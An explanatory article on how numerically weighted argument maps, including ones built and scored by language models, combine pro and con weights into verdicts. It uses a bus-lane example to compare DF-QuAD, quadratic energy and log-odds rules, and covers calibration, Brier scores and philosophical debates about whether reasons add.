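# How numerically weighted argument maps fail in AI-assisted deliberation

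## What a weighted argument map is and what a calibrated verdict would be

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a claim. A weighted argument map gives each argument, and in some designs each link between arguments, a numerical weight. A formula combines the weights into a single score for the claim at the top of the map, and that score is the verdict. Lawyers, planners and online debaters have used various kinds of argument map over more than a century, mostly building them by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write the arguments and assign the weights.

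Weighted argument maps are appealing because a reader who thinks the verdict is wrong can look for the argument responsible, change its number and see how the score changes, which isn't possible with a bare opinion. A score of 0.59 looks like a 59% chance, but whether it should be read that way depends on how earlier scores from the same method compared with what happened afterwards.

### The parts of a map

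Suppose a city is about to add a bus lane to a main route, and people disagree about how it will affect ridership. A small map of the dispute might look like this.

| Item | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| A year after the bus lane opens, ridership on the route will be at least 10% higher | Root claim | 0.5 |
| Ridership rose after a similar lane opened elsewhere | Pro | 0.6 |
| A travel-time model points to more riders | Pro | 0.5 |
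| Riders in a survey expect to travel more often | Pro | 0.4 |
| Ridership has been falling for years | Con | 0.5 |
| Long construction closures will drive riders away | Con | 0.4 |

The root claim is the claim the whole map is about. Each claim or argument has a base score, a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't yet account for its supporters and attackers. The root claim's base score of 0.5 is neutral. Links run from each argument to the claim it supports or attacks. A combining rule uses these links to adjust each base score for supporters and attackers, and the result is called the final strength. Nothing supports or attacks the five arguments here, so they keep their base scores and only the root claim's score changes. DF-QuAD, a widely used rule, pools supporters and attackers separately with diminishing returns, then takes the difference between the two sides. It raises the root claim's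 score from 0.5 to 0.59.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, define the same parts formally as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that assigns each argument a base score in [0, 1]. Researchers call this structure a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework and the combining rule a gradual semantics. Freedman and colleagues allow only trees, in which exactly one path leads from each argument to the root. An argument is pro if that path contains an even number of attacks and con if the number is odd. For example, if someone replies to the construction argument that crews will work at night, the reply is pro because it attacks an attacker.

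The number on an argument is more ambiguous than it looks in the diagram. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, the computer scientist Henry Prakken points out that a box in such a map may hold a whole argument, with premises and an inference, or just a statement that can be true or false. The 0.6 on the argument about the similar lane elsewhere might measure how certain it is that ridership there rose, or how relevant a rise there is to this route. A well-documented success in a very different city would score high on the first and low on the second. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) describe a configuration that scores the two separately. The validity of the argument sets its base score, and the validity of its relation to the claim above sets a weight on the link. In their simpler configuration,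 one number covers both.

### From Franklin's letter to language models

People were cancelling reasons against each other before argument maps existed. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was considering a job offer, and described how he made hard decisions. He listed reasons in two columns, Pro and Con, over three or four days. Then he estimated their weights and struck out whatever balanced, whether one reason against an equal one or one against two lighter ones. On the bus-lane sheet, the travel-time model cancels the years of falling ridership (0.5 each), and the rider survey cancels the construction closures (0.4 each). Only the similar lane elsewhere remains, so Franklin would have decided in favour of the claim. This method doesn't settle how confident he should have been, and he granted that reasons lack the precision of algebraic quantities.

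In 1913, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore introduced a way to chart the evidence at trials (Goodwin, 2000, *Wigmore's Chart Method*). Circles and squares stand for facts and testimony, and arrows for inferences. A doubled arrowhead marks a strong inference and a question mark a weak one. One chart covers the murder case Commonwealth v. Umilian. The victim had falsely accused Umilian of planning bigamy, which suggests a motive for revenge. The wedding had gone ahead anyway, which weakens the motive, but the two men still met every day, which restores it. Wigmore used no numbers and no formula. He thought nobody had yet discovered the laws by which a mass of mixed evidence supports a conclusion, so the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be".

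Around 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems for planning disputes. These record the issues, the rival positions on each, and the arguments for and against those positions, so that people can raise objections while a plan can still change. Kialo, a debate website that opened in 2017, brought trees of pros and cons to the general public and added ratings. Its users rate how much each argument affects the claim above it, and the site sorts arguments by their average rating. Users vote on the main thesis separately, so the figure at the top of a Kialo debate is the average of those votes and isn't calculated by combining the argument ratings.

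Language models made it easy to turn a claim into a computed verdict. The 2024 system of Freedman and colleagues prompts a model for one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. A deeper version also prompts for one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two. The model then scores every argument, DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. In one of their examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false, and lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the label. Han and colleagues find four stages across later systems: constructing the arguments and links, assigning strengths or preferences, applying the formal rule, and turning its output into a decision.

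Other projects begin with what people have said. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes work in which language models turned both meeting transcripts and comments from the online consultation platform Polis into issue-based maps. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) turns debates into maps in which every argument has a starting strength. It is still hard to say where those strengths should come from. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, calls the choice "critical yet underexplored" and notes that earlier work had mostly used controlled settings with hand-curated graphs.

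### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

A method is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% turn out true. Accuracy is cruder: count every score above 0.5 as a yes and every other score as a no, and accuracy is the share of correct answers. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, uses the whole number. For each claim, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it did not) and square it, then average over all N claims:

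Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25.

Suppose the city makes the same ridership claim about ten routes, and a bold method and a cautious method each forecast all ten.

| Route | Did the claim come true? | Bold forecast | Squared error | Cautious forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
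| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 6 | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 7 | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 8 | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 9 | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
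| Average | | | 0.1825 | | 0.16 |

Both methods are right on eight routes out of ten. The cautious method is also calibrated, because four of the five claims it put at 0.80 came true, as did one of the five it put at 0.20. The bold method was 95% confident in its verdicts, but only 80% of them were right. Its Brier score is worse than the cautious method's by 0.0225, which is the square of the 0.15 gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

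Timid scores can hurt a method's Brier score as much as bold ones. Suppose a third method gave 0.59 to each claim that came true and 0.41 to each claim that did not. It would be right about all ten claims, but its Brier score, 0.168, would still be slightly worse than the cautious method's. Calibration is not enough by itself either. Half of these ten claims came true, so a method that answered 0.5 every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones.

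Ten forecasts are too few to show that the bold method is miscalibrated, though. Even if its 95% were accurate and the routes were independent, it would miss two or more times out of ten about 9% of the time. Only a method with a record can be calibrated, and a serious test needs many claims with known outcomes. A single map supplies one. Whether ridership on the bus-lane route rises by 12% or falls, the result won't show whether 0.59 was the correct number.

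Accuracy figures do not show whether a system's scores are calibrated. Freedman and colleagues reported their 2024 system's accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, which they had neither validated nor tuned. This measure treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99, so the results leave open whether either score matches the probability that the claim is true.

### Questions with a later answer and questions without one

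The ridership claim can be checked on a set date by counting passengers, and the result can be added to the forecasting record. A later count can't settle whether the city should build the bus lane. Even if ridership rose by 15%, a shopkeeper who lost her parking spaces could reasonably call the lane a mistake, because she and the bus riders disagree about how much parking matters against shorter trips. The verdict's score has no frequency to match, so it makes no sense to call the verdict calibrated or miscalibrated.

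Policy disputes usually contain some factual claims, which a careful map-maker can take out and forecast separately. The ridership claim is itself one of the reasons for building the lane.

Another workaround is to replace the value question with a factual one about people. The debate collections that Han and colleagues use do this by recording whether a reply changed the original poster's view, which side of a public debate gained more audience support, and whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. Anyone can test calibration against these outcomes, but good results would show only that a method can predict audiences and judges, not that the winners were right.

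For the value question itself, other properties can be tested, the simplest being stability under rewording. A tester restates the claim or an argument without changing its content, runs the method again and compares the scores. If "the city should build the bus lane" gets 0.62 and "building the bus lane is the right choice for the city" gets 0.48, the score depends on something besides the reasons. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, propose a related check in training, a penalty equal to the variance of the scores a model gives to paraphrases of one argument.

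A map is faithful to the debate if each argument on it goes back to something a participant said and sits on the side where the participant put it. Both papers by Freedman and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, to mean that the verdict follows by calculation from the arguments and scores on the map. A verdict can be faithful in that sense even if the map is wrong about what people said. To measure coverage of positions, someone lists the positions that people took, preferably before seeing the map, and counts how many appear on it. If the shopkeepers spoke for an hour about parking and the map only has arguments about buses, coverage is poor whatever the score. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses argument maps for a related problem, judging summaries of what members of parliament said.

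A map can pass all these tests even if half the city rejects how it weighs parking against travel time. The tests are useful for catching bad reporting and erratic scoring, but they cannot show that the verdict is right.

### Three things a score can mean

The 0.59 on the ridership claim could be a probability of truth, meaning that about 59 of every hundred claims with this score will come true. It could be a degree of justification, meaning how well the arguments on the map, taken together, support the claim. Or it could be popularity, meaning how many people accept the claim or how readily an audience would accept it.

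The same kind of arithmetic is used for all of them. Freedman and colleagues compute a claim's score with DF-QuAD and print it as a "confidence" percentage beside the label True. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* also uses DF-QuAD, but treats the result as an argument's acceptability. *Have You Been Convinced?* uses a gradual semantics to help detect whether a discussion was persuasive.

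Prakken argues that anyone who builds or evaluates such a scoring system has to state which aspect of strength it models. He distinguishes three kinds. Logical strength is how well the premises support the conclusion, either alone or given all the relevant counterarguments. Dialectical strength is how well an argument is holding up, or could hold up, in a critical discussion. Rhetorical strength is the power to persuade. An argument can be stronger in one sense and weaker in another. "The lane makes buses faster, so more people will ride" has one step for an opponent to attack. "The lane makes buses faster, so trips get shorter, so more people will ride" has two, which makes it dialectically weaker, but it may persuade an audience that accepts each small step but not the single large one.

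A neutral base score of 0.5 means different things depending on whether scores are probabilities or degrees of justification. As a probability, it means that, before anyone has argued about them, half of all such ridership claims are expected to come true. If new lanes produce a 10% rise only three times in ten, the base score should be 0.3. As a degree of justification, 0.5 means only that no argument has counted yet. The 2026 system of Freedman and colleagues learns from claims labelled true, uncertain or false, which it converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. A middling score there means that the available information does not warrant accepting or rejecting the claim. If ninety out of a hundred such claims later proved true, the scores could still fit that definition, but they would have been badly off as probabilities.

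The prompts that produce base scores can blur the meanings further. In the 2024 system, the prompt asks for the model's confidence that an argument makes "a compelling case", based on both its support for the claim and its truthfulness, and then for the "likelihood" that the argument is valid. It also asks for well-calibrated estimates. But nobody observes whether an argument was valid the way somebody counts passengers, so there is no record to check the estimates against.

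What counts as an error depends on which meaning is chosen. If two hundred residents send in the same complaint, a measure of popularity should count it two hundred times, but an estimate of probability that did so would treat one piece of evidence as two hundred. Suppose angry drivers fill the consultation site, and their average rating of the construction argument, 0.9, replaces its base score of 0.4. DF-QuAD then lowers the root claim's score from 0.59 to 0.465, and a cut-off at 0.5 changes the verdict from true to false, although the closures will last as long as before.

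## Choosing the rule that combines the numbers

The rule has to be chosen before the weights are assigned, because raters need to know how a weight will affect the claim. Suppose someone rates the argument about the similar lane at 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, a lone supporter at 0.6 closes 60% of the distance between the claim's base score and 1, so it lifts a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.80. Under the quadratic energy rule, another widely used formula, the same argument lifts the claim only to 0.63. A rater who thought the argument should take the claim to 0.80 couldn't express that under the quadratic energy rule, because even a lone supporter at full strength can lift a neutral claim only to 0.75.

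Map-builders don't always work in that order. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* bases its starting strengths partly on the log-probabilities of a language model's output, so a high weight partly reflects how confident the model was when it extracted the argument from a debate. The quadratic energy rule then treats that confidence as a degree of support, for a carbon tax for example, without converting one into the other. DF-QuAD doesn't convert it either. In the paper's worked example, a claim starts at 0.7, has one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6, and ends at 0.71. DF-QuAD would have given 0.76.

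### Three rules on one map

DF-QuAD grew out of an earlier rule called QuAD, which computed one score from the pros and another from the cons, and averaged them only if both sides had at least one argument. A neutral claim with a single pro at 0.6 scored 0.80, but adding a con with strength 0 triggered the averaging and lowered the score to 0.65. Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed DF-QuAD ("DF" stands for "discontinuity-free") as a replacement in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*.

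The first step in DF-QuAD is to pool each side. Subtract every strength on that side from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1:

Pros: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.88

Cons: 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70

The second step is to take the difference, here 0.18 in favour of the pros. The last step moves the base score by that fraction of its distance to 1 if the pros are ahead, or to 0 if the cons are ahead. The bus-lane claim has a base score of 0.5, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59.

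The quadratic energy rule adds up each side instead of pooling it. The pros come to 1.5 and the cons to 0.9, a difference d of 0.6. A curve then turns this difference, which can be any size, into a fraction below 1:

d² / (1 + d²) = 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.265

The final step is the same as in DF-QuAD, and gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.265 = 0.63. The rule comes from work that treats a map as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) explains the approach. Each argument's score starts at its base score and changes in response to its supporters and attackers until it settles. On a tree like the bus-lane map, the formula gives the settled score directly. The gradual change matters on maps with loops, where two arguments attack each other and neither can be scored first.

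Bayesian addition of log-odds comes from probability theory. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and 0.8 gives odds of 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes's theorem, multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why the philosopher Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, measures a reason's strength by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

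The weights on the bus-lane map aren't likelihood ratios, so they need to be converted. One natural conversion turns a strength s into the ratio (1 + s) / (1 − s). A lone argument then has the same effect on a neutral claim as under DF-QuAD, so any disagreement between the two verdicts comes from how the rules combine arguments. Here are the ratios for the five arguments in base-2 logarithms, where each unit doubles the odds.

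| Argument | Strength | Likelihood ratio | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lane elsewhere | 0.6 | 4 | +2.00 |
| Travel-time model | 0.5 | 3 | +1.58 |
| Rider survey | 0.4 | 2.33 | +1.22 |
| Years of falling ridership | 0.5 | 1/3 | −1.58 |
| Construction closures | 0.4 | 1/2.33 | −1.22 |
| Total | | 4 | +2.00 |

The odds start at 1 and double twice, to 4, which is a probability of 0.80.

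### Why the same inputs give three verdicts

The last calculation resembles Franklin's method of cancelling pros against cons. The two cons cancel the travel-time model and the rider survey, so only the similar lane elsewhere determines the result. The quadratic energy rule cancels the same pairs and is also left with 0.6. Its result is lower only because its curve shrinks small differences.

Under DF-QuAD, adding two equally strong arguments on opposite sides can still change the verdict. With only the similar lane on the map, the verdict is 0.80. Adding the travel-time model and the years of falling ridership, which are equally strong, lowers it to 0.65, and adding another such pair, the survey and the closures, lowers it to 0.59. Each pair raises the combined strength of both sides, so the unpaired argument adds less to the difference between them.

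With a cut-off of 0.5, all three rules would label the ridership claim true when it starts at 0.5. If it starts at 0.3, with the same arguments and weights, DF-QuAD gives 0.43, quadratic energy 0.49 and log-odds 0.63. The first two rules would then label the claim false, and log-odds would still label it true.

When a rule adds log-odds, the verdict also depends on how it converts argument strengths into log-odds. One published rule, modelled on a multilayer perceptron (a type of neural network), adds the raw strengths to the natural logarithm of the odds. An argument at 0.6 then multiplies the odds by 1.82 instead of 4, and the bus-lane claim gets 0.65.

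*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how far apart the rules' results can be. The claim that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain starts at 0.5, with one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives 0.19, quadratic energy 0.37 and a rule based on exponentials 0.41. The paper also lists 0.62 for the perceptron rule, but the formula it prints for that rule gives 0.35. Log-odds with the conversion used for the bus lane would give 0.09.

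### What happens as arguments pile up

Two pros against one con, all at strength 0.5, give the pros a modest lead. Choosing a rule to combine the numbers means deciding how, if at all, the verdict should change when the map grows but the pros still outnumber the cons two to one.

| Pros and cons, all at 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
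| 4 against 2 | 0.594 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 against 5 | 0.515 | 0.93 | 0.996 |

In DF-QuAD, each side's pooled strength approaches 1 as arguments are added. Ten pros of strength 0.5 pool to 0.999 and five cons to 0.969, a difference of only 0.03. If each strength is read as the chance that an argument is sound, and the arguments are independent, the pooled number is the chance that at least one argument on that side is sound. On a long map that chance is close to 1 for both sides, so the verdict drifts back to the base score even when the debate is lopsided.

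A single argument with a strength of 1 brings its side's combined strength to the maximum. Alfano and colleagues point out that if each side has at least one such argument, DF-QuAD returns the base score, whatever else is on the map. A model that often assigns 1s can therefore produce a long, detailed map whose arguments have no effect on the score.

Quadratic energy and log-odds instead depend on the difference between the two sides' totals, so their scores move closer to certainty as arguments are added, even if the ratio stays at two to one. A score of 0.996 is reasonable when ten separate pieces of evidence support a claim and five oppose it, if each multiplies or divides the odds by three. The same score is far too high if a language model wrote the fifteen arguments as variations on four ideas. A model can produce ten arguments as easily as two, so the number requested in the prompt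 can determine how certain the verdict sounds.

Alfano and colleagues object to rules that depend only on the lead. In their example, a claim with base score 1 has two attackers at full strength, and quadratic energy gives it 0.2. The score stays at 0.2 when they add any number of equally strong arguments, half on each side, even if the debate is then almost evenly split. One of their remedies multiplies the lead by its share of the total strength on both sides. With five extra arguments on each side, this raises the claim's score to 0.9. On the bus-lane map, it gives 0.51.

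Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score means. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After two heads and no tails, the probability that it favours heads is 0.69. After 52 heads and 50 tails it is still 0.69, because the other 50 heads and 50 tails cancel out. So the lead is the right measure in a case like this if the score is a probability of truth. It is the wrong measure of popularity, because an audience that splits 52 to 50 is divided, while one that splits 2 to 0 is unanimous.

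### What the axioms guarantee

Researchers usually defend a combining rule by listing axioms, also called principles, that any sensible rule should satisfy, and proving that theirs does. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, set out thirteen. Several are housekeeping, such as the requirement that an argument's name must not affect its score. These do more of the work:

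| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotony | An extra supporter never lowers the score, and an extra attacker never raises it |
| Reinforcement | A stronger supporter or a weaker attacker never lowers the score |
| Strict Franklin (balance) | Adding a supporter and an attacker of equal strength leaves the score unchanged |
| Strengthening and weakening | If one side matches the other argument for argument and has something left over, the score moves its way |
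| Resilience | A base score between 0 and 1 never ends at exactly 0 or 1 |
| Inertia | One new supporter closes at most half the distance between the score and 1 |

Such lists help find real defects. Amgoud and Ben-Naim tested QuAD on a claim with one supporter at 0.8 and two attackers at 0.8 and 0.9. The attackers outweigh the supporter, so the claim should lose strength. But it rises to 0.42 if it starts at 0.2, and falls only if it starts higher, for example from 0.7 to 0.48. QuAD violates the strengthening and weakening principles, which makes it unsuitable for judging debates.

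In the same paper, Amgoud and Ben-Naim incorrectly state that DF-QuAD satisfies strict Franklin. Adding the evenly matched travel-time model and falling ridership to the bus-lane map lowered DF-QuAD's verdict from 0.80 to 0.65. DF-QuAD meets only a weaker condition, which is that the claim keeps its base score if the two sides match completely.

Some principles are incompatible, so a list of principles for a rule to satisfy also reflects preferences. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, consider whether one strong attacker should outweigh several weak ones. If a winner of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, asserts something and three students deny it, most people would believe the medallist. In a debate about the best YouTuber, the number of followers may matter more than who they are. Amgoud and colleagues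 prove that no rule can always favour quality and also always favour quantity, and that either policy rules out letting several weak attacks exactly offset one strong one. The common rules make this choice implicitly. With one pro at 0.9 against two cons at 0.5, DF-QuAD and log-odds favour the claim (0.575 and 0.68), while quadratic energy narrowly rejects it (0.495).

None of these principles depends on whether claims turned out to be true, so a rule can satisfy them and still be badly calibrated. For example, suppose the log-odds rule multiplies the total by a constant k before converting it to a probability. The bus-lane verdict is 0.67 with k = 0.5, 0.80 with k = 1, and 0.94 with k = 2. As long as no argument has a strength of exactly 1, every positive k satisfies every principle in the table except inertia. But if 80% of the claims with maps like this one come true, only k = 1 gives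 the right probability, so choosing k requires a record of claims and their outcomes.

Inertia can rule out the correct probability. If a claim has even odds and someone finds evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the claim's probability should rise to 0.80, but inertia allows at most 0.75. Amgoud and Ben-Naim adopted the principle because they didn't want one good supporter to give a fallacious argument a high score, as when DF-QuAD raises a claim from 0.1 to 0.991. That worry is sensible if the numbers are degrees of justification, but if they are probabilities, a positive result from a very reliable test should move them that far.

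They also designed a rule that satisfies all thirteen principles. For a base score b and a lead d of the pros over the cons, the score is

1 − (1 − b²) / (1 + b × 2^d)

The formula gives the bus-lane claim 0.57. But its result never goes below b², however much the cons outweigh the pros, so a claim that starts at 0.5 can't fall below 0.25. Even if a thousand strong, independent findings all contradicted the ridership claim, the rule would still give it a one-in-four chance.

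The principles are better suited to matching a rule to a purpose. In work relating QuAD to other decision methods, Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues call the search for a "universally best" method ill-posed. They recommend comparing the methods' assumptions as well as their outputs, with help from people who know the subject of the decision.

### Whether reasons add up at all

All these rules assume that each argument has a strength of its own, which a formula can combine with the strengths of other arguments. Moral philosophers have disputed that assumption for decades.

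The "contrast argument" compares two cases that differ in a single factor. In James Rachels's example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but the child slips, and the man watches him drown. If the two men seem equally bad, the argument goes, killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this assumes every factor adds the same amount wherever it appears. If factors can multiply, a factor that makes no difference in Rachels's cases may make a large difference in others.

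People make the same inference about maps when they delete an argument and call the change in the score its contribution. Deleting the rider survey from the bus-lane map lowers the DF-QuAD verdict by 0.04. Adding the survey to an otherwise empty map would raise the verdict by 0.20. DF-QuAD isn't additive, but its departures from addition depend only on the arguments' strengths, so it would shrink the survey's contribution by the same amount if the other arguments were equally strong but about something else.

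Kagan's objection is related to G. E. Moore's earlier idea of "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but much less useful apart.

Jonathan Dancy's holism goes further, holding that something can be a reason in one case and a weaker reason, no reason or the opposite reason in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* collects Dancy's examples. A promise normally gives you a reason to act, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. If a person enjoys something, that is normally a reason to help them do it, unless what they enjoy is humiliating people. The years of falling ridership on the bus route could likewise count for or against the claim. If ridership fell because people are moving out of the area,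 the decline counts against it. If people stopped riding because the buses were slow, the decline could count in its favor, since a lane that speeds up the buses might win them back.

Even when each reason has a settled strength, those strengths may not predict how the reasons combine. Prakken, in work on what he calls the accrual of arguments, describes a jogger for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home. Together they may be less unpleasant than either alone, or even pleasant enough to be a reason to run. The logician John Horty gives a medical example in which two symptoms each suggest a different disease that calls for the same drug, but together suggest a third disease for which that drug is wrong. Prakken's response is to weigh the combination as a new reason instead of counting its members separately. Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, defends a similar view,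 that the combined weight of several reasons is the weight of the larger reason they make up.

Nair's answer is to say exactly when strengths add. Write l(H, E) for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that evidence E gives hypothesis H. For two pieces of evidence, probability theory guarantees that

l(H, E and E′) = l(H, E) + l(H, E′ given E)

The last term measures what E′ contributes once E is known. If the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that neither changes the probability of the other once we know whether H is true, the term equals l(H, E′) and plain addition is correct. Nair's counterexample involves John and Bill, who avoid each other. Hearing that John will be at a party supports the hypothesis that exactly one of them will come, and so does hearing that Bill will be there, but hearing both refutes it. The formula handles this correctly because, once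 we know John is coming, the news about Bill counts decisively against the hypothesis. A map that stores one number per argument can't record that the effect of the news about Bill depends on whether we already know John is coming.

Nair thinks probabilities have the wrong structure for reasons to act and turns to a decision-theoretic account by the economist Itai Sher. In one of Sher's examples, a treatment would prolong your life by at least one year and also by at least two. Both facts are reasons to take it, but adding their weights counts the first year twice.

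Chris Tucker keeps addition but gives each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is how much it helps make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how much it helps make the alternatives impermissible. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this "dual-scale" view into a formal argumentation system in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*. An option is permissible against a rival if the total justifying weight in its favour is at least the total requiring weight in the rival's favour. To be permissible overall, it must pass this test against every alternative.

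They illustrate it with a puzzle called Café or Kid. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and be severely burned, go to the café, or stand and watch. Saving the child and keeping the promise both seem permissible, but just watching does not. In Tucker's numbers, avoiding the burns gives watching a justifying weight of 500 against saving the child, which has a requiring weight of 100, so watching passes that comparison. Going to the café also avoids the burns, so watching has a justifying weight of 0 against it and fails, because the promise has a requiring weight of 25. Saving the child has a justifying weight of 100 and passes both of its comparisons, against requiring weights of 0 for watching and 25 for going to the café.

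One fixed score per option can't reproduce these verdicts. Watching would need to score at least as high as saving the child, and the café higher than watching. The café would then score higher than saving the child, making the rescue impermissible. The case violates what Yu and colleagues call "reason independence", the assumption that an option has the same reasons in its favour whatever the alternative. Avoiding the burns is a reason to watch if the alternative is saving the child, but not if the alternative is the café. The same can happen when the root claim is that the city should build the bus lane. The lost parking spaces count against the lane if the alternative is to leave the street alone, but not if it is a tram line that would remove the same spaces.

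The simplest reply from defenders of weighing is that holism is a view about where weights come from. A coerced promise has no weight and an ordinary one has plenty, but holism allows us to add the weights once the circumstances have fixed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the circumstances into "disablers", which switch a reason off, "enablers", which switch it on, and "amplifiers" and "attenuators", which strengthen or weaken it. In reply to the problem of overlapping reasons, *Normative metaphysics for accountants* distinguishes derivative reasons from "load-bearing" ones and lets only those contribute weight. In Sher's example, that would stop the first year of life from counting twice.

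Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends addition, provided that we add up only the values of things that are valuable in themselves. The knife and fork are then no counterexample, because what matters is the meal they make easier to eat. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, turns the objection against particularists, who think context affects reasons in ways that no finite set of principles can capture. Berker argues that if they are right, the framework of reasons they rely on also breaks down.

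These replies make addition defensible, but they require someone to do the hard part first, which is to identify the reasons that actually matter and adjust their weights to the circumstances. A system that prompts a model for one number per argument, without showing it the other arguments, skips that step.

### An undercutting argument as the test case

Suppose a resident points out that the other city made its buses free in the same month that its lane opened. This is an undercutting argument. It breaks the link between the rise elsewhere and the claim, because free fares alone could explain the rise, but it gives no reason to think that ridership will stay flat on the new route. The resident's point is well documented and gets a strength of 0.9. The verdict depends on where the map-maker puts the argument.

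| Treatment | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Add it as a con against the root claim | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Let it attack the argument about the similar lane | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Delete the argument about the similar lane | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If free fares explain the whole rise, the last row is right, because the similar lane no longer counts as evidence. The remaining pros and cons then balance, and the three rules agree. Adding the point about free fares as an ordinary con is a serious mistake, especially under log-odds, where the loss of one piece of evidence is counted as strong evidence that ridership won't rise.

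Attacking the argument itself comes closer, but can leave some of its strength in place. Under quadratic energy, one attacker can never remove more than half of an argument's strength. Even if the resident's point had a strength of 1, the similar-lane argument would keep 0.3 of its 0.6 and the verdict would be 0.54. Amgoud and Ben-Naim discuss this problem with a standard example from logic. "Tweety is a bird, therefore it flies" loses all its force when someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The principle of resilience forbids such a total loss. They keep the principle but call it optional, because their formulas use only strengths and links and so can't distinguish the penguin objection from a difference of opinion about restaurants.

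*Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) builds the distinction into the structure of the map. Every argument has a slot for an undercutter, and if the undercutter is accepted, the argument's weight must be zero. The weight can also depend on which other statements are accepted, so a failed premise can strengthen an argument as well as weaken it. For example, an argument for buying a car that assumes its safety is average becomes stronger if the car turns out to be very safe.

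The link weights that Han and colleagues use are a simpler way to represent an undercutter. Their formula multiplies an argument's strength by the weight of its link, so a link weight of 0 removes the argument's influence but leaves its own score unchanged. That suits the bus-lane case, where nobody doubts that ridership rose in the other city. But the link weights are inputs that no argument on the map can change, so whoever sets the weight must already know about the free fares.

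In Nair's terms, the undercutter is a case where addition fails. The rise elsewhere has a likelihood ratio of 4. The free fares alone are no evidence about this route, so their ratio is 1. Multiplying the two gives 4, but the facts together have a ratio of only 1, because with free fares the other city would have gained riders whether or not bus lanes work. A holist would call the free fares a disabler. A defender of weighing can accept that and say that the rise elsewhere never supported the conclusion. Both would delete the argument, so undercutting doesn't show that weighing is hopeless, but it does count against any procedure that fixes the weights one by one and never revisits them.

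Partial undercutting is harder to weight. If the other city had made its buses free only for pensioners, the rise there would still be some evidence for the lane. The strength of the fares argument doesn't determine how much evidence remains, since a perfectly documented discount might explain a tenth of the rise or nearly all of it. To set the weight, someone has to estimate how many of the new riders were pensioners.

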